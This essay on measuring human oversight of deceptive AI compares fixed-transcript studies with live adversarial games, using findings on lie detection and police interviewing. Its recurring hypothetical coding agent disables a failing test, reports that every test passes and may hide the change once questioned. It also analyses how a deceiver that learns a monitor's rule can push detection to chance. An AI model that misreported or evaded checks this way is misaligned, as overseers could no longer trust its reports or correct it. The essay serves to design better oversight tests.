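# Testing oversight with live adversarial games and with fixed transcripts

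## What a transcript study and a live game measure

Human oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does and what it reports about its work, and stepping in when something is wrong. Some of those reports may be misleading, so overseers also need to notice deception. Researchers test this ability either by showing people fixed records of what someone said and asking which statements were honest, or by putting people in a game with an opponent who tries to fool them and can reply to what they say. Psychologists have studied how well people can tell when other people are lying since at least 1941, mostly using judges who took no part in the conversation. The game is closer to how a supervisor of an AI system might work, but it is harder to run and its results are harder to interpret.

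An AI coding agent might report that it has repaired a fault in a billing program and that every test passes, when it actually disabled the one test that failed. Its supervisor starts with the log and can take her time comparing the summary at the end with the commands above it. She may find the command that disabled the test if the log contains it, but if the log contains only the summary, careful reading won't help her.

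So she asks the agent whether it changed any of the tests. An agent that has disabled a test may answer differently from one with nothing to conceal, and the difference is evidence that did not exist until she asked. But her question also warns the agent that she may check the tests, so it can describe the change as routine tidying or switch the test back on before she looks.

The deceiver is the person or AI system that tries to create a false belief. A reader is a judge who sees only a fixed record of an exchange (text, audio or video) and cannot affect it, while a live judge takes part in the exchange. In a static study, readers rate outputs or conversations that the researchers fixed beforehand. In a live game, which has rules and pay-offs, the deceiver and the judge take turns and can respond to each other. A fixed record can also show people responding to each other, as in a recorded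 interrogation, but a study that uses it is still static because the reader cannot influence the suspect.

### What "interactive" bundles together

The idea that give-and-take changes deception comes from communication research. In *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?*, Burgoon, Buller and Floyd (2001) set out four properties that make an exchange more or less interactive. Contingency means what each party says depends on what the other has said. Transformation means the parties depend on each other and get feedback, so the exchange develops as it goes. Participation means everyone both sends and receives messages. Synchronicity means they do so in real time. The supervisor has none of these when she only reads her log. Once she starts typing questions, she has all four, or the first three if she leaves an hour between messages.

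Burgoon and colleagues used the list to design an experiment that varied participation by comparing lying in conversation with lying in monologue. They also name features besides the main four that may matter, including whether a machine carries the messages, how much the parties can see and hear of each other, whether each knows who the other is, and whether a record remains. A chat with an AI system differs from a face-to-face conversation on most of these, so applying results from one to the other calls for some care.

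The lack of faces and voices is probably not the main disadvantage of reading a transcript. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. They found that people told lies from truths about equally well from transcripts, audio alone and video with sound, and less well from silent video.

The four properties describe the channel, but a test of oversight also has roles and stakes. "Interactive" often refers to five differences of this sort, and an experimenter can switch each one on or off separately.

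The judge may question the speaker, an experimenter may do so from a script, or nobody may. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine summarises two findings about questioning. Merely hearing a speaker questioned makes people believe the speaker more without judging more accurately, which he calls the probing effect, but strategic questions can raise accuracy. Elicitation means drawing out evidence with questions that honest and dishonest speakers answer differently. If a scripted interviewer does this well, the evidence is in the transcript for any reader to use, so a gain in accuracy from good questions is not necessarily a gain from live judging.

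The person who questions a speaker may or may not be the one who judges whether the speaker is lying. In 224 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo collected, the speaker was interacting with somebody while lying, but the judge was a third party, for instance someone who watched a videotape. The judge was the speaker's own partner in only 33 groups. Eleven studies deliberately varied whether the judge was a partner or an onlooker, and both kinds of judge told lies from truths about equally well. Across the five studies that measured trust, partners rated speakers as more truthful than onlookers did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Onlookers were slightly more accurate in comparisons between whole studies (54.1% correct against 52.3%), but the controlled result deserves more weight, because those comparisons include only 18 groups of live partners and the studies differ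 in many other ways.

Whether the deceiver can see suspicion is separate from whether the judge asks questions. A supervisor who puts the same six questions to every agent in the same words reveals much less suspicion than one who follows up sharply on the fourth answer. In interpersonal deception theory, Buller and Burgoon's account of lying in conversation, deceivers react to signs of suspicion, and their targets react in turn to signs that the deceiver has noticed. Adaptation is the deceiver's side of this exchange, a change of behaviour in response to suspicion or to knowledge of how the judge decides. A system that has learned what its monitor looks for can adapt before anyone asks it anything.

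If the parties meet again, both can learn. In 21 experimental comparisons that Bond and DePaulo pooled, judges who had some earlier exposure to a speaker got 55.9% right, against 52.3% for judges who had none. The deceiver can build a reputation for honesty and later exploit it. Bond and DePaulo suggest that a shrewd liar would tell the truth on trivial matters and save deceit for the occasion with the largest reward. Their data provide little evidence on this, since they left out studies in which speaker and judge knew each other beforehand.

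Only about 12% of the groups of judges in the same collection had any special incentive to catch lies, whereas around 40% judged speakers who had a special reason to want to be believed. A supervisor's verdict, by contrast, decides whether the code goes into the product, and rejecting honest work also does harm. These stakes affect how suspicious the supervisor should be, and they give the deceiver a reason to try to be believed.

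A test can have some of these features without the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that April, describes mental health tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, in place of an older method with fixed dialogues. These conversations are contingent and develop over many turns. However, the score is the share of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policy, and no one in the conversation has to decide whether to believe anything. The test could fairly be called interactive, but it doesn't measure how well a suspicious human judge does against a deceptive system.

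### Lies, truths and the base rate

A judge's overall score can hide a difference between accuracy on lies, the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and accuracy on truths, the share of truths that the judge calls true. In a typical experiment from Bond and DePaulo's collection, 41 people each judged 16 messages from 16 different speakers, and a typical message lasted 52 seconds. The average score was 54% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Among the 207 groups whose results can be split this way, judges recognised 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies, so they did slightly worse than guessing on the lies.

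This lopsidedness comes from truth bias, the tendency to judge more statements honest than the evidence warrants. Judges called about 57% of messages true, although in 343 of the 384 groups exactly half the messages were lies. Levine measures the bias as the share of messages that a judge calls honest. This measure works well enough when half the messages are lies, but badly for a supervisor whose system is honest 95% of the time and who believes 95% of its reports. Her trust is about right on average, even if she believes every false report and doubts some of the true ones.

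The share of statements that are in fact deceptive is the base rate, and 50% is a convenience of the laboratory. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, a 2025 reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, calls the even split "ubiquitous". A formula that Levine developed with Hee Sun Park gives the overall score at any other base rate:

overall accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

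The average judge correctly identifies 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies. When half the statements are lies, the judge's overall accuracy is 0.5 × 61.34 + 0.5 × 47.55, or 54.4%. If only 5% are lies, accuracy rises to 0.95 × 61.34 + 0.05 × 47.55, or 60.7%, even though the judge is no better at identifying either truths or lies. The accuracy of a judge who believes every statement rises from 50% to 95%.

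If 50 of 1,000 claims are lies, the average judge catches about 24 of them and wrongly labels about 367 honest claims as lies. Roughly one in sixteen of the claims the judge labels as lies is actually a lie. When half the claims are lies, that share rises to about 55%.

Real base rates can be lower still. OpenAI took records of its staff's coding sessions with AI agents, had GPT-5.5 redo the final step of each, and ran an automated monitor over the results. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, the monitor rated 0.01% of them at 3 for misaligned behaviour and none at 4. Misaligned behaviour is a wider category than deception, so this is not a base rate for lies, but finding one case in 10,000 is a very different task from finding one in two. OpenAI's human reviewers face a different rate again, because they mainly read transcripts that the monitor has already rated 3 or 4. The proportion of bad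 cases they see therefore depends on how accurate the monitor is. Anyone who builds a test for such reviewers has to decide which of these base rates to imitate.

Using the formula to predict a score at a new base rate assumes that the two component accuracies stay the same when the base rate changes, and researchers disagree about whether they do in live conversation. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, ran three experiments (with 120, 205 and 243 participants) that varied the share of lies in an interactive task. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of truths, whether judges took part or only watched. Burgoon (2015), in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, objected that the formula describes results without explaining them, that the experiments were based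 on a misunderstanding of interactive deception, and that other data show people's judgments changing with how deceptive a message is. In reply, Park and Levine (2015), in *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, reanalysed her data and concluded that people are largely insensitive to whether a speaker is lying, even in live interaction.

Part of this disagreement doesn't matter to someone designing a test. The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds for any judge. The 2014 experiments support the claim that the two accuracies stay steady in the tasks they used, where the experimenters set the share of lies. The accuracies may not stay steady when a deceiver chooses when to lie. Bond and DePaulo point out that liars who can pick their setting should pick the one where their targets are most trusting, and accuracy on lies would then be lowest in the settings where lies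 are told.

Warning the judges may not fix this. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations* (2014), raters heard beforehand that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers would be telling the truth. The warning influenced their early impressions. By the end of each statement, raters who expected mostly truths leaned towards belief, but those who expected mostly lies showed no matching lean towards disbelief. *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares two explanations of how people judge. One is that people presume honesty because it makes communication much more efficient, a benefit that outweighs the occasional deception. The other is that people make the best use of whatever information they have, as in Bayesian reasoning. The explanations agree on many predictions but suggest different remedies for an over-trusting supervisor. Better information should help a supervisor who already weighs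 the evidence, while one who presumes honesty first needs something to trigger suspicion.

### One fixed deceiver, or the worst one allowed

Even if a study measures both accuracies perfectly, at the right base rate, it measures them only against the particular deceivers who produced the transcripts.

A little notation helps here. Let A(j, d) stand for the accuracy of a judge who follows rule j against a deceiver who follows strategy d, with the base rate and the behaviour of honest speakers held fixed. A static study estimates A(j, d₀), where d₀ is whatever the recorded deceiver happened to do. An adversarial test looks for the lowest accuracy that any permitted deceiver can force:

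min A(j, d), over all strategies d in the permitted set D

If d₀ belongs to D, this minimum cannot be higher than the static figure, but we cannot tell from the static figure how much lower it is.

Game theorists found the same gap in arms control. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping to a legal obligation, assuming that the other party will plan any violation strategically. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) begins with an ordinary statistical test for telling a real discrepancy from measurement error, which becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data. It also covers the case in which the inspector announces and commits to a strategy. The minimum above rests on the same harsh assumption, that the deceiver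 knows j and chooses d in response.

A toy example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose a cue, such as a vague answer to a direct question about the tests, appears in 80% of lies and 10% of truths, and the judge calls a statement a lie whenever the cue appears. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the judge gets 80% of the lies and 90% of the truths right, for a score of 85%. The deceiver then learns the rule and gives vague answers in only 10% of its lies, the same rate as honest speakers. Using the same rule, the judge still gets 90% of the truths right but only 10% of the lies, and its score falls to 50%.

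If the deceiver never gave a vague answer, a judge who stuck to the rule would score 45%. But a judge who noticed could reverse the rule, treating vagueness as a sign of honesty, and score 55%. When the judge can change the rule, the best score available from this cue is 50% plus half the difference between its rate in lies and its rate in truths. The deceiver therefore does best by making vague answers equally common in both.

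When lies are rare, overall accuracy can stay high even after the judge stops catching most of them. If 5% of cases are lies and the judge's accuracy on lies falls from 80% to 10%, its overall accuracy falls only from 89.5% to 86%, which could be mistaken for a temporary dip.

Human lies rarely offer a cue as strong as this one. According to *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), a later analysis of the same kind of experiments, weak differences between liars and truth-tellers limit accuracy more than people's mistaken beliefs about lying do, and widening those differences helps more than teaching people which cues to watch. Judges average only 54%, so an adaptive liar can't lower their accuracy much. But that average may also mislead, because Levine attributes it to a few transparent liars who usually give themselves away, while most people lie quite well. Ignoring truth bias, if judges caught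 16% of liars without fail and tossed a coin over everyone else, they would average 54% overall but 50% against the good liars. The 54% is an average over many speakers, so it doesn't apply to a supervisor who works with one AI model every day if that model lies well.

The result depends heavily on what D contains. In the toy example, if precise false answers were easy to check, so that the deceiver could reduce its vague answers only to 40%, the judge's score would stop falling at 65%. Similarly, an agent that cannot edit its log cannot remove the command that disabled the test. Oversight looks safer than it is if D is too narrow, and every judge looks ineffective if D includes deceivers who can do things that no real system could.

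The minimum also assumes that the judge's rule is fixed, but a live judge has more rules to choose from than a reader because some rules involve asking questions. Live accuracy can therefore be higher or lower than static accuracy, depending on whether the judge gains more from asking questions than the deceiver gains from being asked. Adaptation can also affect results from transcripts. The deceiver in the toy example needed live play to learn to cut its vague answers, but if researchers recorded it afterwards, readers who relied on that cue would score 50% from the transcript. A study can separate the two effects by giving the record of each game to matched readers, who come from the same population as the live judges.

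Even a live game measures the judges' minimum accuracy only by luck, because its deceivers are whichever people or models took part, with the time and incentives the experimenters gave them. If these deceivers get the judges down to 60%, better ones might have got them lower.

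## Police interviews, live and on tape

Police officers usually judge the honesty of people they have questioned themselves, yet most experiments on this skill show them videotapes of interviews that someone else conducted. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, a doctoral thesis in psychology at Göteborg University, Hartwig (2005) tested whether officers would do better if they could ask the questions. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people who watched a taped interview did at least as well as those who had questioned the suspect. But the questioners were students working from a script, so they couldn't choose their own questions.

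In Hartwig's Study I, officers could question suspects however they liked, without a script. Thirty criminal investigators, with an average of nearly 22 years in the police, each received a case file and a map. Each then interviewed a student who either had or had not taken part in a mock drug deal, and also watched a tape of a colleague's interview. The officers judged 17 of 30 suspects correctly (56.7%) both when interviewing and when watching. Hartwig had expected them to beat chance in both roles and to be more accurate when watching, but neither happened.

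With only 30 verdicts per role, the true accuracy in either role could be anywhere from about 39% to 73%. But the result agrees with Bond and DePaulo's comparison of partners and onlookers, and with Levine's view in *Active Deception Detection* that merely interacting or asking questions works about as well as watching.

The officers' interviews also varied widely in the number and type of questions and in how often the officer interrupted. Long experience had apparently not led these officers to a shared method that worked. Hartwig discusses how this may be because people in such jobs rarely find out whether they were right, as when a customs officer lets a smuggler through and never learns of it.

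### Withholding the evidence

An interviewer often has evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. In one set of American interrogations that Hartwig reviews, detectives typically began by presenting this evidence, and some interrogation manuals recommend doing so. Hartwig and her colleagues thought this wasted the evidence's main value for catching lies. They developed the strategic use of evidence, a method in which the interviewer withholds the evidence until the suspect has given an account.

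In their mock theft, guilty students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while innocent students touched the same briefcase during an errand there. The interviewer therefore had witnesses who placed each suspect in the shop, and each suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. This evidence applied to guilty and innocent students alike, so it could not identify the thief by itself.

The interviewer first asks for a free account of the day, without mentioning any evidence. Innocent suspects tend to include the shop and the briefcase, because they expect the truth to clear them. The thief doesn't know whether anyone saw him, so he tends to leave both out.

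The interviewer then asks the thief specific questions about the facts that the evidence covers, such as whether he went into the shop or touched a briefcase. He has to guess what the police know. If he says yes, the evidence can't contradict him, but he has placed himself at the scene. Denying it is safe only if the police have no evidence that he was there. Liars in the experiments tended to deny. When the interviewer then reveals the fingerprints, they contradict the story the thief has already told. If she had revealed them first, he could have explained them just as an innocent visitor would.

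Later versions release the evidence in steps. In an example from *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, the interviewer first says only that the police have information about a recent visit to the central station. In the last step, the interviewer reveals that a camera filmed the suspect collecting a package from a deposit box there at 7.30 p.m. on 24 August. A liar who denies the visit, then admits it but denies collecting the package, has contradicted both himself and the evidence.

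Study II tested only the timing of disclosure. Experimenters interviewed the mock thieves and the innocent visitors, revealing the evidence either at the start or at the end, and other students judged the tapes. According to the thesis's abstract, these observers were right 61.7% of the time when disclosure came late and 42.9% when it came early. The thesis's fuller account has slightly larger groups and gives 60.9% and 42.2%, which would be 39 and 27 correct verdicts out of 64 if each observer judged one suspect. Guessing would get about 32 right, give or take 4, so the evidence that late disclosure beats early disclosure is stronger than the evidence that it beats guessing.

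The improvement was also uneven. After late disclosure, observers recognised 67.6% of the lies but only 53.8% of the truths. Hartwig suggests they treated a contradiction as a sign of lying but didn't treat a story that fitted the evidence as a sign of honesty.

The judges in Study II watched taped interviews and never met or questioned a suspect, so anything they gained from late disclosure came from what was on the tape. In Study III the judges did the interviewing. Eighty-two police trainees each questioned one mock suspect, and half of the trainees first took a course of about three hours. The course didn't cover how liars look or sound. It taught trainees to pick out the incriminating facts in a case file, plan questions around them and withhold them until the end of the interview.

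Trained interviewers correctly judged whether the suspect was lying in 35 of 41 cases (85.4%), compared with 23 of 41 (56.1%) for untrained interviewers. The trained group did about equally well on lies and truths. Liars, but not truth-tellers, contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them. The more a suspect's story contradicted the evidence, the more likely trained interviewers were to call the suspect a liar. The untrained interviewers' verdicts showed no such pattern.

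To score 85.4% by relying on contradictions alone, the trainees would have needed contradictions to be about 71 percentage points more common among liars than among truth-tellers. Readers cannot find a cue that strong in ordinary recorded lies.

Suppose Hartwig had instead given both groups of trainees the same recorded statements. If the interviewers had opened with the evidence, the liars' stories would fit it, and the trained group would have little to find. If the interviews had been well run, both groups would have the same contradictions to find. The test would measure whether trainees notice contradictions but not whether they can elicit them, because someone else would already have decided what to ask and when to reveal the evidence.

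### Expert interviewers and the students who watched them

Study III does not show how well an outsider would have done watching tapes of the trained interviewers. *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) made that comparison with a different set of experts.

Jarrett (2014), writing for the British Psychological Society in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, describes the procedure. Thirty-three students played a difficult quiz for cash, each beside a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. When the experimenter left the room, they had a chance to look at the answers. A professional interrogator, qualified in the confession-oriented Reid technique, then interviewed each student for about four minutes. The interrogator asked how they knew the answers they had got right, how someone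 might cheat, and what their partner would say when interviewed next. Much like Hartwig's thief, a cheat who is asked the last question has to commit himself without knowing what the interviewer can learn.

The interrogator judged all 33 students correctly. In a second experiment, five US federal agents conducted 89 interviews in their own styles. They were right in 87 about whether anyone had cheated, and in 85 about who had done it.

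Levine and his colleagues then played tapes of the interviews to students. On the first set, 136 students averaged 79.1% accuracy, according to the paper's abstract, though Jarrett gives 92.7%. On a random sample of 36 interviews from the second set, 34 students averaged 93.6%. The students couldn't choose the questions or follow up on the answers, yet they did far better than the 54% typical for people judging recorded statements. This suggests that recordings preserve much of the gain from good questions.

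Written transcripts can preserve the gain too. Liars interviewed several times usually try to repeat the same story, so inconsistency between interviews is normally a poor sign of lying. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) used an interview style that makes such repetition difficult. Students and police officers read the transcripts, and those given no guidance on what to look for were right about 75% of the time. Scores ranged from 60% to over 90% across the different instructions readers received.

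### How much the confessions explain

All four cheaters in Levine's first experiment confessed before the interview ended. In the second, interviewers obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating. Nobody confessed falsely in either experiment.

| Judge or rule | First experiment (4 of 33 cheated) | Second experiment (cheating in 40 of 89) |
|---|---|---|
| Call everyone honest | 87.9% | 55.1% |
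| Call everyone honest unless there is a confession | 100% | 93.3% |
| Expert interviewers | 100% | 97.8% |
| Students watching tapes | 79.1% | 93.6% |

The expert in the first experiment never had to recognise a lie that the liar kept up to the end. Believing everyone would have been right 29 times out of 33, and if the students saw tapes in the same mix, they did worse than that. The second experiment is a better test because cheating was common, but a viewer who judged people guilty only when they confessed would have scored almost exactly what the students scored. Unless the researchers cut the confessions from the tapes, the students' 93.6% accuracy is very weak evidence of how well they can judge a denial.

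The agents did contribute something beyond the confessions. Of the 55 interviews without a confession, six were about games in which someone had cheated. The agents made two mistakes across the 55, so they must have caught at least four of the six. This is impressive, but six cases are too few to estimate how often agents would catch liars who don't confess.

The confessions still have some value. Levine argues that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies afterwards, through a confession or contrary evidence, and very few by watching the speaker. A supervisor who gets an AI agent to admit that it disabled a test has learned what she needed to know. But a confession depends on the speaker's reasons for giving one. A student who admits to peeking at quiz answers has much less to lose than a suspect who faces prison, and the first interviewer made it even easier to confess by saying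 that cheating for money would not be so bad.

This kind of reassurance carries a risk of false confessions. Russano et al.'s *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course* summarises research in which playing down a suspect's blame, bluffing about evidence and shutting down claims of innocence can make false confessions more likely. Levine's experiments included 78 interviews about games in which nobody had cheated. Finding no false confessions in 78 interviews is still compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

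Only six experts took part in the two experiments, so their success is weak evidence about police officers or federal agents in general. The questions also seem to matter more than the job title. In *Diagnostic Utility*, Levine, Blair and Clare report six studies in which subtle changes to the questions predictably moved accuracy above or below chance. In the first three, useful questions raised accuracy above 70% for both student and experienced judges. In the fourth and fifth, the questioning made accuracy worse. Levine said in Medical Xpress' *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014) that bad questions "can make honest people appear guilty".

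Viewers may also succeed partly because they see many similar tapes. In *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, Brennen and Magnussen (2022) point out that people who judge a long series of statements learn what is normal for that series, whereas an investigator usually has one statement and nothing to compare it with. They suggest scoring only each judge's first verdict.

Blair, Levine and Vasquez (2015), in *Producing deception detection expertise*, gave 19 graduate students feedback on their judgments of taped interviews in which people denied or admitted cheating. The students' accuracy rose from 69% to 89% over five sets of tapes, but fell to 46% when they then judged suspects in a mock robbery. Their skill at judging cheating interviews did not carry over to the new kind of case.

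### Later tests and a rival technique

Later research supports the mechanism more firmly than it supports Hartwig's headline score. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz and Watson, 2020) pooled experiments on early, late and gradual disclosure. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and more when disclosure was late or gradual than when it was early. But Oleszkiewicz and Watson also saw signs that small studies were inflating some of the effects, and they advise considerable caution about the sizes.

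Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength*, had 101 people play a thief in interviews by video call. Late disclosure again produced more contradictions, both with the evidence and within the suspect's own story. Because every participant played a guilty suspect, the experiment cannot show how well contradictions separate guilty people from innocent ones.

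A judge needs that separation, because innocent people also contradict the evidence when they forget things or misunderstand a question. Brennen and Magnussen, who are sceptical of most verbal lie detection, still rate strategic use of evidence as by far the most promising method for human interviewers, but they would treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt. This distinction matters most when lies are rare. If one interviewee in twenty is lying, even Hartwig's trained interviewers would be wrong in about three out of every four accusations.

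Studies that do measure accuracy have conflicting results. *Improving Professional Observers' Veracity Judgements by Tactical Interviewing* (Sandham, Dando and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which police interviewers trained in strategic use of evidence scored 65%, against 43% for officers who interviewed in their usual way. Its own results are much less favourable. Players in a board game were either builders working on an Olympic stadium or saboteurs pretending to be builders. An experienced police interviewer then questioned them, with about 12 pieces of evidence per player. The interviewer revealed the evidence all at once at the start, all at once near the end, or piece by piece, asking for an explanation each time and challenging weak explanations.

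Thirty serving officers then watched 12 interviews each. They scored 68% when the interviewer revealed the evidence piece by piece, 51% when the interviewer held it all until late, and 48% when it came first. Sandham and colleagues offer two reasons why late disclosure failed here. The interviewer had to keep the suspect's whole story and a dozen facts in mind at once, and honest players faced a lot of evidence at the end with little chance to explain it. The thefts in Hartwig's study involved only a few pieces of evidence, and she wrote that future studies needed to test more complicated crimes.

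Some of these researchers developed the piece-by-piece technique themselves, so an independent test would carry more weight, but their figures are still useful for comparing judges. In an earlier study of the same three techniques, the police who conducted the interviews averaged about 70% accuracy with piece-by-piece disclosure. Lay people who watched recordings averaged 71%, and police observers averaged 68%. When the evidence was disclosed late and all at once, all three groups were near 50%. The method of questioning changed accuracy by around 20 points, but whether the judge was in the room made almost no difference.

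These results come from suspects who had little reason or opportunity to study the interviewer's method. In Hartwig's Study IV, the suspects from Study III described what they had been trying to do. About 60% of the liars had planned a strategy beforehand, compared with 37.5% of the truth-tellers, but the plans helped little against a trained interviewer. Of the liars who faced one, 41.9% expected to be believed, but only 14.3% were.

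A liar who understood the technique could do better. The thief could say that he had been in the shop and moved a briefcase out of the way, which is close to what the innocent visitors said. If every thief did this, the contradictions would disappear and the trained interviewers would lose the cue their course had taught them to create. To find out how far accuracy falls, a study would need repeated interviews or liars who had read the training materials. Sandham and colleagues note that real guilty suspects have a similar advantage where the police must disclose evidence before the interview, as in the UK, because they have time to prepare a story that fits it.

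Researchers have started to try police interview techniques on AI systems. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) adapts several, including strategic use of evidence, to infer whether a language model saw a particular entity during training. The coding agent's supervisor could use the same approach to catch a lie, by asking the agent which test files it changed and only then mentioning that she has the version history. If the agent already knows she can read the history, it has no reason to deny a change recorded there, so she would need another record that it doesn't know about.

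## Liars in conversation and in monologue

The trained interviewers in Hartwig's experiments did well because they planned their questions around evidence the suspect didn't know about. Most people who hear a lie have no such plan. According to Buller and Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory, two-way conversation favours the liar. If so, someone who talks with a deceiver will do worse than someone who only listens, and studies that use recordings will overstate how well live judges detect lies.

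Burgoon and colleagues give the example of an employee who slips a false message into a conversation with her supervisor. Suppose she blames a client for a missed deadline. When the supervisor frowns or asks a pointed question, she sees that she hasn't convinced him, so she adds another detail to repair the story and tries to sound more relaxed. The conversation also builds rapport, which makes him more willing to believe her. He may even fill a gap in the story himself by suggesting that the client must have been on holiday, so that she only has to agree. He also has less attention for checking her replies because he is working out his own.

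Conversation is demanding for liars too, because they have to invent a story, answer at once and watch how the listener reacts. Under the theory, liars should therefore start awkwardly and improve as the conversation settles into a routine.

There is some direct evidence that people reveal their suspicion and that speakers react to it. Burgoon, Buller and colleagues (1995), in *Interpersonal Deception*, paired friends and strangers for interviews and made some interviewers moderately or highly suspicious. The suspicion showed in the interviewers' nonverbal behaviour, and the interviewees noticed it and changed their own behaviour in response. But the interviewers still noticed deceit when it was there, so the liars' adjustments did not hide it completely.

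### The 2001 experiment

Burgoon, Buller and Floyd compared dialogue with monologue to test whether conversation itself helps liars. They report 64 student participants, but the group sizes in their results imply 64 pairs. Half the students brought a friend of the same sex, and the experimenters paired the rest with strangers. One member of each pair was the speaker and the other the listener.

The speaker answered questions from a set of cards. After a warm-up, the topics were the most significant person in the speaker's life, a recent mistake, the most unpleasant job they had had to do, and responsibility. A black number on the card meant the speaker should be truthful. A coloured number meant the speaker should fall short of the whole truth by lying outright, being vague or leaving things out. Half the speakers gave two truthful answers and then two deceptive ones, and the other half did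 the reverse. In the dialogue condition, the speaker and listener discussed each topic and could ask each other questions. In the monologue condition, the speaker went through all the topics while the listener said nothing.

The listeners did not know that the speakers had instructions to deceive. The experimenters told them that their main goal was to keep the interaction flowing smoothly. Afterwards, speaker and listener went to separate rooms, watched a tape of one truthful and one deceptive answer, and rated the speaker's performance. Three trained coders also rated the speaker's nonverbal behaviour on all four topics. These are some of the average ratings, on seven-point scales:

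| Rating | Dialogue, truthful | Dialogue, deceptive | Monologue, truthful | Monologue, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's own rating of content and fluency | 5.14 | 4.35 | 4.75 | 3.91 |
| Listener's rating of content and fluency | 5.27 | 5.26 | 5.03 | 4.57 |
| Coders' rating of involvement | 5.38 | 5.17 | 4.48 | 4.22 |

Speakers thought that deceiving made their answers worse by about 0.8 points in both conditions. Listeners who heard a monologue also rated the deceptive answers lower, by about half a point, but listeners who took part in a conversation rated deceptive and truthful answers the same. This is the paper's best evidence for the theory, although the result is only just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.049).

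The evidence on rapport is less consistent. Friends reported more rapport, similarity and trust after dialogue than after monologue (5.14 against 4.68). Strangers showed a smaller advantage for dialogue on the first of the two topics they rated and none on the second.

The abstract reports that dialogue made detection less accurate, but the results are much weaker than that suggests. Accuracy on deceptive answers was lowest early in dialogue, but the relevant tests gave p-values of 0.077 and 0.093, and the paper describes the second as significant. Dialogue gave liars no clear extra advantage as the conversation went on. Friends and strangers were about equally accurate.

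The way the experiment measured accuracy adds to the doubt. Speaker and listener each rated the truthfulness of every answer from 0 to 10, and the listener's error was the gap between the two ratings. Speakers rated their truthful answers 9.62 on average and their deceptive ones 2.35. Listeners were off by about 2.0 points on truthful answers and 5.2 on deceptive ones. A listener who couldn't tell lies from truths and rated every answer 7.6 would have been off by almost exactly the same amounts. The real listeners may have had some ability to tell them apart, but we can't tell from their average errors, because the measure combines that ability with how much listeners tend to believe.

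Measured accuracy also depends on how big the lies are. Speakers' ratings of their truthful and deceptive answers were 6.05 points apart in dialogue and 7.65 apart in monologue. That difference could be chance (p = 0.12), but if people do tell milder lies in conversation, the listener who always answers 7.6 will look more accurate there without noticing anything. This would hide some of the advantage the theory predicts. Burgoon and colleagues suggest a cleaner test in which confederates control how much the speaker deceives.

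Even a clear result would have come from people who weren't looking for lies, whereas the coding agent's supervisor knows that a report may be false and checks it as part of her job. The monologue listeners also sat in the room with the speaker, who could watch their faces, so the experiment compared two kinds of live audience rather than a live audience with readers.

### Taking part and looking on

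Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon (2003), in *The effects of participation on the ability to judge deceit*, had conversation participants and outside observers judge the same speakers. The participants rated the speakers' performance more favourably and were less accurate at detecting deception. The theory predicts this, but the result may not be independent support, since the 2001 paper mentions that the same three researchers had already compared participants with observers using the experiment reported in that paper.

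Leniency is the better supported of the two findings. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled, partners also judged speakers more truthful than onlookers did, but they were no better or worse than onlookers at distinguishing lies from truths. Both results can hold because extra trust lowers accuracy on lies and raises it on truths. The loss on lies still matters for a supervisor who must not let a disabled test through.

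Besides rapport, leniency could come from a tendency to presume honesty by default, which Levine (2014) argues people have. If so, an onlooker starts out trusting too, and taking part in the conversation adds little leniency.

In *Deception and Communication Media*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, Brundell (2011) found that whether senders and receivers could interact made no significant difference to how often receivers believed senders or how accurately they caught lies. A null result from a modest set of laboratory studies can't rule out a small effect, but it fits the pooled accuracy figures better than it fits the theory.

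In later experiments, Brundell took messages that two senders had recorded either on video or as sound only, and added or removed the picture before playing them to new judges. How easily the judges caught the lies depended on how the sender had recorded the message, not on how the judges received it. This is probably because people lie differently on camera, and the difference stays in the recording. The result is only suggestive, because there were just two senders and their messages were chosen for being especially detectable or believable. If it holds generally, a transcript preserves much of the liar's adjustment to the situation, even though the reader was never part of it.

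### Why questioned speakers look honest

Adaptation to suspicion once seemed to explain an odd finding about questions. In *The Effect of Probing on Deceivers and Truthtellers* (Buller, Comstock and colleagues, 1989), 91 students conducted 148 interviews about answers to a personality test. The interviewees either told the truth or lied about all their answers. For the first minute, the interviewer asked only whether each answer was "true" or "false". Half the interviewers then asked why and kept following up until they understood the reason.

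Interviewers who probed in this way rated the speakers as more honest than other interviewers did (11.25 against 10.19 on a two-question scale), whether or not the speakers were lying. This was an early demonstration of the probing effect. The interviewers did not yet know that anyone might lie. When the experimenters told them and asked them to judge whether each speaker had lied, probing made no difference to their judgments.

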